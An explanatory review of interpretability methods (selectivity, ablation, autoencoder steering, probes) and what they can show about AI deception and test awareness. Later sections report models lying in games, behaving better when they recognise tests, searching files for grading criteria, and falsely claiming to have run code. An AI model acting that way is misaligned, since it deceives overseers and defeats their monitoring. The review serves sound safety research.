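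A unit's selectivity is only a rough guide to which class an intervention on it will damage most. A simple classifier given each unit's class index for all 365 classes correctly predicted the most damaged class 38% of the time in networks it was not trained on. This is far above chance, but most of the predictions were wrong. Part of the reason may be that the bed unit's concept is not itself a class but supports several classes.

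The choice of outcome matters just as much for rare behaviour in a language model. If 1 text in 1,000 requires recognising deception, a model that completely lost this ability would drop by at most 0.1 percentage points in overall accuracy.

### Training networks to be more or less selective

Per-class accuracy doesn't settle whether networks need selective units in the first place. Ablation removes a unit from a network that learned to work with it, so it cannot show whether the network could have learned to do without it. Leavitt and Morcos therefore changed the training objective to

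$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} - \alpha \times \text{mean class index}.$$

A negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity and a positive one rewards it. They trained 20 copies of each network at each setting. For an 18-layer network on Tiny ImageNet, the results were:

| | Mean class index | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.35 | 51.6% |
| $\alpha = -1$ | 0.22 | 53.6% |
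| $\alpha = -3$ | 0.12 | no significant difference from ordinary training |
| $\alpha = 5$ | higher than in ordinary training | about 25% |

Reducing selectivity further, to below about 0.10, lowered accuracy by increasing amounts. In a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10, selectivity could fall by a factor of 2.5 with no loss of accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of 2 points. Rewarding selectivity significantly reduced accuracy in both networks, even at the smallest setting in the first.

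The penalty could shift selectivity from single units to weighted sums of units instead of removing it. Leavitt and Morcos looked for the weighted sums with the highest class index and found that these also became less selective as the penalty increased, except in the last two convolutional layers, where the maximum hardly changed. A linear probe might therefore still have found clear class information in layers whose individual units were no longer selective.

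This is strong evidence that image classifiers can do well with much less class selectivity than they normally learn. It is weaker evidence about the selective units of an ordinary network, because the penalty produces a different network. An ordinary network may rely on its bed unit even if another network could recognise bedrooms without one. Leavitt and Morcos also measured overall accuracy, and they measured selectivity for classes rather than for concepts such as "bed".

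Other results suggest that selectivity has some use. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes a study whose single-unit ablations agreed with Morcos and colleagues, but which found selectivity mildly beneficial when it ablated many units together. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that class selectivity matters during the first epochs (passes through the training data). A network might need selective units while it learns and depend on them less afterwards.

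### Stimulating face cells in monkeys

The nearest equivalent of steering in a brain is microstimulation, in which an electrode passes small pulses of current into the tissue and makes nearby cells fire. *Microstimulation of inferotemporal cortex influences face categorization* (Afraz, Kiani and Esteky, 2006) used it to test whether monkeys rely on face-selective activity. Two macaques saw a noisy image for 54 milliseconds and then looked at one of two targets to report "face" or "non-face". The researchers first measured each site's selectivity, then stimulated 31 sites with a $d'$ for faces above 1, along with 55 others.

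Stimulation shifted choices significantly towards "face" at 19 of the 31 face-selective sites. It did so at only one of the other sites, whose $d'$ of 0.94 was just under the cut-off. No site showed a shift towards "non-face". A site counted if it showed an effect in any of three time windows. This makes false positives more likely, but chance alone would produce only about two among 31 sites.

More selective sites also tended to produce larger shifts. When stimulation came 50 to 100 milliseconds after the image appeared, a site's $d'$ correlated with the size of the shift (r = 0.64). When it came in the first 50 milliseconds, before visual signals normally reach this area, the correlation was 0.15 and not significant. Selectivity therefore predicted the effect of an intervention here, unlike in the image classifiers of Morcos and colleagues. One likely reason is that Afraz and colleagues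 measured a behaviour that matched the concept, telling faces from non-faces, rather than overall performance.

However, the experiment tested clusters of cells, not single units. Afraz and colleagues chose face cells because they occur in clusters, and found larger effects where neighbouring sites also preferred faces. *Somatosensory cortex microstimulation modulates primary motor and premotor cortex neurons* cites an early estimate that a single pulse of 40 microamperes directly excites cell bodies up to 400 micrometres away. Pulses also excite passing nerve fibres, which can activate cells much farther away. Imaging work cited in *Local Neuronal Responses to Intracortical Microstimulation in Rats' Barrel Cortex* found that directly activated cells are sparse and scattered, and that moving the electrode by tens of micrometres activates a very different group. The experimenter therefore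 can't tell which cells caused the change in behaviour.

Effects can also extend beyond the preferred category. *The effect of face patch microstimulation on perception of faces and objects* reports that stimulating face areas strongly distorted how monkeys perceived faces, but also affected some other things, such as apples and cartoon houses. Many of these resemble faces, so the cells may respond to a category broader than faces. This explanation is harder to apply to a second experiment, *It is not just the category*, in which Kumar, Mergan and Vogels (2022) stimulated an area that responds most to bodies. They expected to change only decisions about bodies, but stimulation also changed choices between faces and objects and between houses and objects, and its effect depended on where the answer targets were on the screen. If they had tested only bodies against objects, they could have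 mistaken a broad effect for a specific one.

Silencing cells instead tests whether a behavior depends on them. Afraz, Boyden and DiCarlo (2015), in *Optogenetic and pharmacological suppression of spatial clusters of face neurons*, found that clusters of face cells contribute to telling male faces from female ones. *A causal relationship between face-patch activity and face-detection behavior* reports that monkeys became worse at finding faces when a drug silenced one of 12 face areas. Injections outside the area and searches for other kinds of object served as the controls needed to test whether the effect was specific to that area and to faces.

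### Comparing latents with supervised features

In an artificial network, a researcher can change one unit without changing its neighbours, but it is hard to know what a successful change should look like. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, chose a task whose mechanism in GPT-2 Small was already well understood. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary". On average, the log-probability of the correct name is about 3.3 higher than that of the repeated name, which makes the correct name about 27 times as likely.

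Earlier work had identified three properties that the model uses: the name that appears once, the name that appears twice, and which comes first. For each value of each property, Makelov and colleagues computed a supervised feature, the average activation over prompts with that value minus the average over all prompts:

$$\mathbf{u}_{\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{a}\mid \text{single name is Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{a}].$$

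To change "Mary" to "Mike" inside the model, they subtract $\mathbf{u}_{\text{Mary}}$ from the activation and add $\mathbf{u}_{\text{Mike}}$. These features show how much control a good set of units could give, so they are a standard against which to judge autoencoder latents. Three tests apply to both:

- Sufficiency: replace the activations with their reconstruction from the features and measure how much of the preference for the correct name remains.
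- Necessity: keep only the average activation and whatever the reconstruction missed, and measure how much of the preference disappears.
- Control: edit one property and check whether the model predicts the same next token as it does with the real activation from a prompt that differs only in that property.

The third test uses swapping to supply the correct answer. An autoencoder could have one latent for each complete combination of names and order, and exchanging one such latent for another would give a perfect result while overwriting all three properties at once. To guard against this, Makelov and colleagues also measured how much of the original activation each edit removed.

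Autoencoders with the standard design did well on sufficiency and necessity when trained on activations from this task, but not when trained on general text. Even the task-trained ones were much worse than the supervised features at edits that removed one latent and added another. Two newer designs came close to the supervised features, and did best when the researchers chose the latents that brought the activation nearest to its target rather than those with the highest F1 for the name. A good detector of "Mary" is therefore not always the best latent to change when replacing "Mary".

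In a control, an autoencoder whose directions were frozen at their random starting values did significantly worse at editing. Automated interpretability scores, by contrast, barely distinguished Korznikov and colleagues' partly frozen autoencoders from ordinary ones. The comparison is loose because the models and autoencoders differ, but it suggests that interventions can reveal poor directions that descriptions of activity do not.

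The successful latents came from autoencoders trained on the same narrow, template-based sentences. Makelov and colleagues also needed to know in advance which properties the model uses, and nobody has a comparable list of properties for deception.

### Do good scores predict good interventions?

Researchers usually choose latents for steering by looking at the texts that activate them. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that this often selects the wrong latents. For each latent, they listed the 20 tokens that its direction most directly promotes. Their input score is the share of the latent's top activating tokens that are on this list. Their output score measures how much amplifying the latent raises the listed tokens in the model's predictions after a neutral prompt.

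Few latents in two Gemma 2 models had both a high input score and a high output score. Latents in early layers tended to have high input scores but output scores near zero, and latents in late layers tended to show the opposite. One early latent was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but moderate steering with it had no visible effect on the topic. Steering with a late latent that had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81 made the model write fluently about hair.

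Selecting latents by output score roughly doubled how often the promoted tokens appeared in generated text. This test is partly circular, because the output score is based on the same tokens. The AxBench benchmark of Wu and colleagues is a better check, since a language model judges the steered text on a scale from 0 to 2. For the 9-billion-parameter model, the scores were:

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
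|---|---|---|
| Latents, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Latents, Arad and colleagues, no selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Latents, Arad and colleagues, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe the improvement as two- to threefold, which is right relative to the first row. Selection raised the score over that of their own unselected latents by a factor of 1.9 in layer 20 and 1.2 in layer 31, but prompting still scored far higher. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that autoencoders can outperform simple baselines, so the value of latents for steering is still in dispute.

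*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of whether scores predict the results of interventions. The researchers trained 90 autoencoders on three language models and compared each one's automated interpretability score with its AxBench steering score. Kendall's rank correlation was 0.30, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42. The more interpretable of two autoencoders was therefore also the better one for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The correlation was 0.54 among autoencoders with about 50 active latents per token and −0.22 among those with about 520, though the negative value was not significantly different from zero.

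Wang and colleagues then selected the latents that most changed the model's confidence in its next token, and report that the correlation fell to about zero. In their outline of the method, they describe this last correlation as one between interpretability and the gain from selection. If so, the result is less damaging than it sounds, because if every autoencoder had gained equally, the correlation with the gain would be zero even though the more interpretable ones kept their original lead.

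The interpretability score in this study came from the yes-or-no detection test. Zhang and Wang point out that such scores do not measure how many concepts a unit responds to, because a long enough description can list several unrelated triggers and still predict activity well. The weak correlation therefore provides little evidence about monosemanticity. The guided autoencoder of Härle and colleagues provides a closer test, and there too, large gains in the monosemanticity score brought much smaller gains in steering.

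A latent that steers towards the right concept can also disturb others. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) measures how consistent a latent's effect is across contexts and how far it spreads to other latents. It then tries to predict both without intervening, using properties such as the latent's direction and how often it is active together with other latents. Choosing latents using these predictions made steering cleaner in new contexts, but whether consistency or spread improved depended on the model.

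### When an intervention misleads

Steering can push a unit far beyond its normal range. Suppose a unit's activity never exceeds 10 and a later unit responds only to values above 15. Setting the first unit to 30 changes the output, although the later unit never responds to it in normal use. When Arad and colleagues steered strongly with the "primary" latent, the model repeated "school" over and over, and steering too strongly with the hair latent made it repeat "hair". A researcher who counted only mentions of the concept would have recorded both as successes. Reporting results at several strengths, including values the unit reaches on ordinary text, reveals such cases.

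Ablation has the opposite weakness, because other units may take over from the ones removed. The mechanism that Makelov and colleagues studied includes three attention heads (components that move information between words) that copy the correct name to the output, and eight "backup" heads that can do so if the main ones fail. They therefore intervened on whole groups of heads. Group ablation needs a control, since removing enough units will damage any behaviour. When Zhou and colleagues removed the ten units that mattered most for a class, accuracy on that class fell by more than 40 points, while removing random units made almost no difference.

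Backup could also explain the negative result in LIP. In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated* (2022), Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues silenced about 1.5 times as much tissue as earlier studies had, on one side of the brain in four monkeys, and followed the effect trial by trial. At first the monkeys chose the target on the opposite side less often. In most sessions this bias had nearly disappeared after 500 trials, although the cells were still silent. It was also weaker in later sessions in the three monkeys that received the same drug repeatedly. An average over a whole session could easily miss such an effect. Jeurissen and colleagues conclude that an area can have a causal role without being necessary. A language model with fixed weights can't learn to compensate during a test, but backup units that already exist can take over at once.

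Swapping can go wrong in a less obvious way, by producing its effect through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Suppose neuron A is 1 on deceptive text and 0 on honest text, but nothing reads it. Neuron B strongly affects the output, but it is 0 on both kinds of text. A researcher tests the direction $\mathbf{v} = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, which gives A and B equal weight. The activity along $\mathbf{v}$ is $1/\sqrt{2}$ on deceptive text and 0 on honest text, so $\mathbf{v}$ looks like a deception direction. Inserting the deceptive value into the honest text changes the activations from

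$$(0,\,0) \quad\text{to}\quad (0,\,0)+\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,\mathbf{v} = (0.5,\ 0.5).$$

B is now 0.5, and the output changes. The researcher would conclude that the model uses $\mathbf{v}$ to represent deception, although A has no effect and B carries no information about deception. The value along $\mathbf{v}$ was normal, but the combination of A and B never occurs on real text. Swapping an autoencoder latent's activity can cause the same error, since a latent is also a direction across many neurons. In this example, swapping A and B separately would reveal the problem, because neither swap would change the output.

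## Which measures support which safety claims

Someone who reports that a "deception" latent was silent may mean that the model has no concept of deception, that it was not deceiving anyone at the time, or only that the latent's activation was zero. These claims need different evidence, and a measure that supports one can be irrelevant to another.

### Five claims about one concept

A developer might make any of these claims about deception:

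- The model carries information about it.
- It is active on this input, so the model is representing deception as it processes the text.
- It is not active on this input.
- The model's behaviour depends on it.
- Changing this unit changes nothing else.

| Claim | Measures it needs | Measures that help | Beside the point |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model carries information about deception | Decoding on held-out inputs, with control tasks | Tests on new kinds of deception | Selectivity, sparseness and coherence of single units |
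| Deception is active on this input | Recall and false-positive rate at the threshold; the base rate | Selectivity on held-out inputs; tested descriptions | Lifetime sparseness; effects of steering |
| Deception is not active on this input | Recall on varied, labelled cases; the probability of deception beforehand | A second detector that misses different cases | Precision, selectivity and coherence |
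| Behaviour depends on deception | Ablation or swapping, with random directions for comparison | Whether the unit's natural activity predicts the behaviour | Decoding accuracy, selectivity and coherence |
| Changing the unit changes nothing else | Interventions, with many unrelated outputs measured | A search for other units with similar directions | Anything computed only from the unit's own responses |

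A probe that detects deception on held-out inputs is enough to show that a model carries information about deception, even if no single unit is selective. Comparing the probe with a classifier that sees only the text is useful because, if both do equally well, the probe may be picking up information about vocabulary, which any language model represents.

Saying that a deception unit is "active on this input" is ambiguous, because the unit might respond when the model deceives someone or when the input merely describes deceit. If it responds to both, we can't tell from its activity which is happening. The labelled test inputs should therefore include novels and news reports about liars.

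The claim that changing a unit changes nothing else is also a claim of absence, and nobody can test every output to confirm it. If a researcher ablates a unit and sees no new errors of some kind on 100 prompts, such errors could still occur on up to 3% of prompts. This is the same bound that applies to a unit that is silent for 100 random concepts. Measurements can support the claim that "none of the 20 behaviours we tested got worse on more than 3% of prompts", but not the claim that nothing else changed.

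### What a silent unit shows

Let $\pi$ be the probability that a text is deceptive before anyone looks at the unit. For a text drawn at random, this is the base rate. If the unit has recall $R$ and false-positive rate $F$, the probability after it stays silent is

$$P(\text{deceptive}\mid\text{silent}) = \frac{\pi(1-R)}{\pi(1-R)+(1-\pi)(1-F)}.$$

With a prior probability of 1%, a recall of 0.6 and a false-positive rate of 0.01, the probability after the unit stays silent is 0.004/0.9841, or about 0.4%. This is a reduction of a little over half. An alarm from the same unit would raise the probability from 1% to 38%.

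Alarms are so much more informative because they multiply the odds of deception by $R/F$, which is 60 here, while silence multiplies them by $(1-R)/(1-F)$, which is about 0.4. Reducing the false-positive rate to 0.001 would make an alarm ten times as strong but would leave the value of silence almost unchanged. To make silence more informative, a developer has to raise recall:

| Recall | Probability of deception after silence | Deceptive texts missed in a million |
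|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.81% | 8,000 |
| 0.6 | 0.41% | 4,000 |
| 0.9 | 0.10% | 1,000 |
| 0.99 | 0.01% | 100 |

The starting probability matters just as much. An investigator who already has reason to think a reply is as likely to be deceptive as honest would still put the probability of deception at 29% after a unit with a recall of 0.6 did not activate.

Several silent units are stronger evidence than one only if they miss different cases. If five units each had a recall of 0.6 and made independent errors, silence from all five would lower the probability from 1% to about 0.01%. If all five miss the same cases, the probability stays at 0.4%, as with one unit. Latents from one autoencoder could easily share their misses, for example if a more specific latent absorbs invoice fraud from all five.

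A developer may also want to claim that a model is rarely deceptive in general. If a detector with a recall of 0.6 raises no alarm on 1,000 randomly chosen conversations, the 95% upper bound on the share of deceptive ones is about 3/(1,000 × 0.6), or 0.5%. If nobody has measured the recall, the developer can't calculate this bound.

### Good scores with unknown recall

A high selectivity index does not reveal how many cases a unit misses. Consider a unit that responds at 10 to some deceptive texts and at 0 to everything else:

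| Share of deceptive texts that activate it | Class index | Precision | AUROC | Probability of deception after silence (from 1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.20% |
| 20% | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.80% |
| 1% | 1 | 1 | 0.505 | 0.99% |

The class index compares mean responses, so when the other mean is 0, it gives a mean of 0.1 the same score as a mean of 8. Coherence scores don't capture this difference either, because they compare only the inputs that activate the unit.

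Tests of a written description can also miss the problem. If 1% of texts are deceptive, a random sample of 1,000 contains about ten deceptive texts. If the unit responds only to two of those ten, a judge who uses the description "deception" to predict its responses makes eight mistakes and is right 99.2% of the time.

AUROC does fall when a unit misses cases, but it averages over all thresholds, and a monitor needs a strict one. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested linear probes on transcripts of agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. The probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979. At a 2% false-positive rate it caught 56.8% of the transcripts with falsification, and at 1% it caught only 18.9%. A broader detector, which also covered concealment and equivocation, had an AUROC of 0.943 and caught 35.9% at a 2% false-positive rate.

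The recall is per transcript, but the false-positive rate is per turn. If a transcript has 20 turns and false alarms are independent, a rate of 2% per turn would flag about a third of harmless transcripts. The activations came from GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed transcripts of Gemini's behaviour. The results therefore show that GLM's activations carry information about whether a transcript contains falsification, but they can't show what was active inside Gemini. *AgentDecept* appropriately claims only that the probes detect a signal associated with falsification and can complement other evidence.

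### A lie and an honest answer in the same words

The best evidence that a model carries information about its own deception comes from cases in which the deception can't be detected from the text. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) builds such a case from two models trained to have different hidden goals. Both models deny having a particular goal, but only one is lying. Once the models' written reasoning is removed, the transcripts have the same structure, so no monitor that reads only these transcripts could tell the two models apart.

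Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe separated the lie from the honest denial with an AUROC of 0.995. At a threshold chosen on other data, its recall was 94% and its false-positive rate was 3%. The probe is a small neural network, more complex than a linear probe, that combines activations from six layers and from all the tokens of the last question and answer. They trained it on about 153,000 transcripts, roughly half of which contained falsehoods. Most of these falsehoods contradict something earlier in the same transcript, so the probe had to generalise to lies about a hidden goal.

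With these error rates, a reply that the probe doesn't flag would have a 0.06% probability of being a lie, down from 1%. This is a far larger reduction than the unit with a recall of 0.6 gives. But the figure applies to false denials by models with goals that researchers had implanted. Hollinsworth and colleagues also define the probe's target more narrowly than deception, as a statement the model believes to be false. This leaves out statements that are true but misleading, so the lack of a flag is no evidence that a reply isn't misleading in this way.

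Cooney and colleagues had earlier found probes ineffective in the same hidden-goal setting, although the models did carry usable information about their lies. A failed probe shows only that one kind of classifier, trained on one dataset, did not find such information.

### One detector for many kinds of deception

A single recall figure for "deception" is an average over whatever kinds of deception the test set contains. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) tests 16 probes, each aimed at a different type of deception, using a synthetic test set for each type. The probe for evasion had an AUROC of 0.999 on its own type, and those for hoaxes and forgery had 0.993 and 0.989. The matching probe beat a general baseline probe for 12 of the 16 types. It ranked among the top three probes for only eight types, compared with the three types expected by chance.

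The researchers also split existing deception datasets in half, chose the best probe on one half and ranked all the probes on the other. The chosen probe came first again 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. The choice was least stable on datasets where all the probes did poorly, which is where a developer most needs to know which probe to use.

Average recall can be misleading when a test set mixes types of deception. Suppose half of the deceptive texts are forgeries, of which a probe catches 90%, and half are misleading omissions, of which it catches 20%. Its overall recall is 55%. For an investigator who suspects an omission, the relevant figure is 20%, so a negative result from the probe is very weak evidence that there is none.

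### The labelled latents that stayed silent

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, tested whether latents labelled "deception" are active when a model lies. They adapted a party game in which one player secretly leads the opposing team. The model receives an invented game history in which it has this role, and the other players demand to know which side it is on. An honest answer probably loses the game. All 38 models they tested lied at least once, but the number of trials ranged from 2 to 30 per model, so this result doesn't show how often the models lie.

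They then examined published autoencoder latents for a Gemma model. Latents labelled "deception and betrayal", "falsehoods in political speech", "deception and manipulation" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive in most of the lies. Only a latent for secrecy in interactions was reliably active. In Llama 3.3 70B, they turned more than 100 deception-related latents down to the minimum and also turned some up, but the model kept lying about its team. Steering worked for an easier concept, as turning down a latent for bananas stopped the model from mentioning them.

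DeLeeuw and colleagues conclude that automatically labelled latents fail to detect or control deception. Their detection results are good evidence that, in this game, the inactivity of these latents tells us little about whether the model is deceiving. They don't report recall or false-positive rates, so we can't say how little. Some of the latents may also be correctly inactive, since a latent labelled for misinformation in the news need not respond to a lie in a party game.

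The steering result is weaker evidence about whether lying depends on the latents. Other units may have compensated, or the autoencoder may have split the relevant activity among latents with unrelated labels. The result does rule out the claim that turning down any one of these latents makes the model honest.

None of this shows that the model lacks information about deception. In a second experiment, DeLeeuw and colleagues gave a Llama model 149 prompts that tempted it to trade on inside information, and compared its latent activations when it made the trade and when it refused. Plots of all the activations separated the two groups fairly clearly. DeLeeuw and colleagues describe this as separating deceptive from compliant responses, but making an illegal trade is not the same as lying about it. The most discriminating latents had labels such as "financial trading transactions" and "quantity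 fields in structured data", so the plots may only separate texts about executing a trade from texts about declining one. Settling the question would require testing a classifier on held-out prompts, with lies and honest reports about the same trades.

### Which examples count as deception?

Every recall figure depends on someone having labelled the deceptive examples correctly. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers do not yet have enough examples they can label with confidence. They are concerned with strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. Three kinds of example look similar but may not qualify:

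- A conditioned response. Researchers have trained a model to give wrong answers to any user named Alice. It need not be trying to make Alice believe anything.
- Role play. Models often lie in test scenarios that cast them as a character, much as an actor says false things on stage.
- A changed belief. When a system prompt told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it was very hard to talk out of this. Its false statement about its identity may have been sincere.

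For role play, Smith and colleagues checked how convincing the scenarios are. They showed several Google models prompts from MASK, a widely used honesty test, and asked whether such prompts were likely in real use. The larger and newer models generally judged most of them implausible, compared with prompts that software developers had written. When asked who would write a MASK prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed an AI safety researcher. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that direct questions like these may prompt doubts that the model did not have before.

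Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to detect deception and used one of the scenarios that Smith and colleagues question. In it, the model plays a trading bot that has acted on an illegal tip, and its manager asks whether it had inside information. A probe that detects the resulting lies may be detecting strategic deception or the performance of a dishonest character. The party game used by DeLeeuw and colleagues has the same ambiguity, which could explain some of the silent latents. Anthropic has also investigated an internal conflation of role play with deception in Claude Opus 4.5.

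Wrong labels can reverse the ranking of two detectors. Suppose a test set for strategic deception has 100 texts labeled "deceptive", but 70 of them are role play and only 30 are strategic. A detector that responds to all of the strategic texts and none of the role play has a measured recall of 0.3. One that responds to all of the role play and none of the strategic texts has a measured recall of 0.7, although it misses all the strategic deception.

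Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid the problem by detecting statements that the model knows are false, without making any claim about intent. This makes labelling easier, but Smith and colleagues point out that researchers must still establish what the model believes, which can change with the prompt.

Instances of deception may also share no common internal signal. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. The program may have no component for this tactic, because each instance can emerge from its search through possible moves. They don't think language models work in quite this way, but the example shows that a system can have a recognisable pattern of behaviour without a single internal feature that produces it. If deception were like this, a model could deceive people while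 every unit that a researcher might label "deception" stayed inactive.

### Awareness of being tested

The most detailed public use of internal units as safety evidence concerns a related concept, whether a model recognises that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use. Developers publish their safety tests in a system card, a document released with a new model.

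Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* compares the activity of autoencoder latents in an early version of the model and the final one. On tests for misbehaviour, the latents whose activity rose most included those for fake or suspicious content, fictional content and machine-generated text. This suggests that the final model represents such tests as artificial more strongly than the early one did, but it does not show that the representation affects what the model does.

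Anthropic used 100 prompts that tempt the model to misbehave. Without intervention, the model said the situation looked like a test more than 80% of the time, and it misbehaved on none of the prompts. The researchers suppressed 14 directions one at a time: ten latents and four directions from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as "this is a fictional scenario" against "this is a real scenario". Suppressing any of them made the model mention tests less often. For most directions, the misbehaviour rate stayed at zero or rose to between 1% and 5%, but for some it rose to as much as 8% or 9%. Suppressing ten randomly chosen latents led to no misbehaviour.

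The random latents make this convincing because they show that the misbehaviour wasn't simply the result of disturbing the model. The size of the effect is less certain. An increase from 0 to 3 in 100 could easily be chance, and 8% or 9% is the highest of 14 results, obtained at strengths that the researchers adjusted to make the effects visible.

Anthropic also checked whether the latents matter without intervention. In 1,000 responses from the earlier version of the model, the natural activity of four of the latents predicted misbehaviour weakly, but better than chance. The system card claims only that these latents account for a small part of the variation in behaviour, which fits the evidence well. An intervention shows that the behaviour can depend on the representation, and the natural activity suggests how much it usually does.

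A model can represent information without that information having much effect on its behaviour. Anthropic reports that the internal representations of Claude Sonnet 5 largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this awareness has so far had only modest effects on behaviour. A probe could support the claim about representations, but showing that the effects are modest requires evidence about behaviour.

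### When the measures disagree

In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic compares three measures of test awareness on the same transcripts. The first is a set of probes derived from contrasting prompts. The second uses a natural language autoencoder, a model trained to turn activations into short written descriptions, and counts the tokens whose descriptions mention a test. The third is the model's own estimate, when asked afterwards, of how likely it was that the conversation was a test.

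All three measures distinguished tests from real use and gave higher values for scenarios that another model had rated as more suspicious, but the correlations between them were small. The probes gave similar scores to real coding sessions and to tests built from real sessions, while the written descriptions and the answers to the follow-up question still differed between the two. Anthropic suggests that the measures may capture different kinds of awareness, or that some of them may be noisy or flawed. In either case, a low score on one measure is weak evidence that the model did not recognise a test.

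The same system card shows why failing to find a latent is weak evidence that a model doesn't represent something. During training, a version of the model often represented that something would grade its work, usually without saying so. The written descriptions revealed this, and probes supported it, but the researchers could not measure it with autoencoder latents. They suspect that either the autoencoders had no suitable latents or their procedure for interpreting latents failed to find them. If they had relied on latents alone, they might have concluded that the model was unaware of being graded.

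The interventions in this system card are harder to interpret than those for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In 200 scenarios, Anthropic suppressed three directions related to test awareness. For comparison, it suppressed five directions from unrelated pairs of sentences, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. Suppressing one of the three test-related directions clearly reduced mentions of testing and increased misbehaviour, but suppressing some of the unrelated directions increased misbehaviour by a comparable amount. The reduction in mentions of testing is therefore better evidence of a specific effect than the increase in misbehaviour.

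Suppressing the model's awareness of being graded changed how it presented its code. For instance, it drew less attention to its own good conduct and less often said that it had followed instructions. The content of its solutions seemed much the same to the researchers, but they did not quantify other effects. The results therefore support the claim that the model's style depends on its representation of being graded, but not the claim that changing this representation affects nothing else.

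### Latents as alarms

Finding transcripts for people to read is a less demanding use of latents. In April 2026, for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic selected latents for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and test awareness, and flagged any training transcript on which one of them exceeded the 99th percentile of a comparison set. A language model then grouped the flagged transcripts and removed those in which the latent was active for an uninteresting reason, such as Claude reading about the concept or writing a story. People reviewed the most worrying groups.

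A threshold at the 99th percentile gives one latent a false-alarm rate of about 1%. With 20 independent latents, about 18% of ordinary transcripts would exceed at least one threshold, so the later filtering is essential. The threshold doesn't determine recall, and Anthropic doesn't claim that transcripts without an alarm are free of deception.

Some of the alarms led reviewers to informative cases. In one transcript, a latent labeled as strategic manipulation was active while the model searched its files for the criteria for scoring its work. In another, the model had been asked to delete files but had no tool to do so, and a latent labeled as guilt over wrongdoing was active as it decided to empty them instead. In both cases, reviewers could judge the action from the transcript without relying on the latent's label.

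The latents' labels were a poor guide to their effects. Anthropic found that latents related to rule-breaking made rule-breaking more likely in some contexts and less likely in others, perhaps because representing an action as forbidden can also lead the model to refuse. Turning down a "rule violation" latent to make the model safer could therefore make it less safe.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a similar search that uses written descriptions of activations instead of latents. In one coding conversation, an early version of the model claimed to have run two game strategies to compare them, although it had no means of running code. The descriptions of its activations at that point included "never actually ran it in the session", and the transcript confirms that the claim was false. But the researchers applied the method mainly to transcripts that other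 monitoring had already flagged, and they report no error rates for it in that analysis. To estimate how often such descriptions are wrong, they would also have to examine honest reports of code that the model had run.

### How much weight should an imperfect unit carry?

Defenders of these methods can argue that an unreliable detector may still be useful. If a unit's activation raises the estimated probability of deception from 1% to 38%, reviewers can use it to decide where to look, even though most of its alarms are false. Smith and colleagues doubt existing tests but think that a detector with any signal could reduce risk. Anthropic recommends making examinations of a model's internals a standard part of safety testing before release. Test awareness is a good argument for this, since a model may recognise a test without showing it in its answers.

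The opposing worry is that a label such as "deception", usually based on a few strongly activating texts, leads readers to assume a test that nobody has carried out. DeLeeuw and colleagues show that such a label can fail badly on a new kind of lie. Smith and colleagues add that a developer needs evidence that a detector works before taking costly action on its results, such as pausing the release of a model.

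The case for using imperfect units is strong when they flag transcripts, because people can read each flagged transcript and discard the false alarms. It is much weaker when they don't respond, because nobody reads unflagged transcripts unless they deliberately sample them, which takes a lot of labelling if the behaviour is rare. At a base rate of 1%, a developer would have to label about 3,000 random transcripts to find 30 deceptive ones. If the unit responded to 18 of the 30, its estimated recall would be 0.6, with a 95% interval from about 0.42 to 0.75. If it then didn't respond to a new transcript, the probability of deception would fall from 1% to somewhere between 0.25% and 0.6%.
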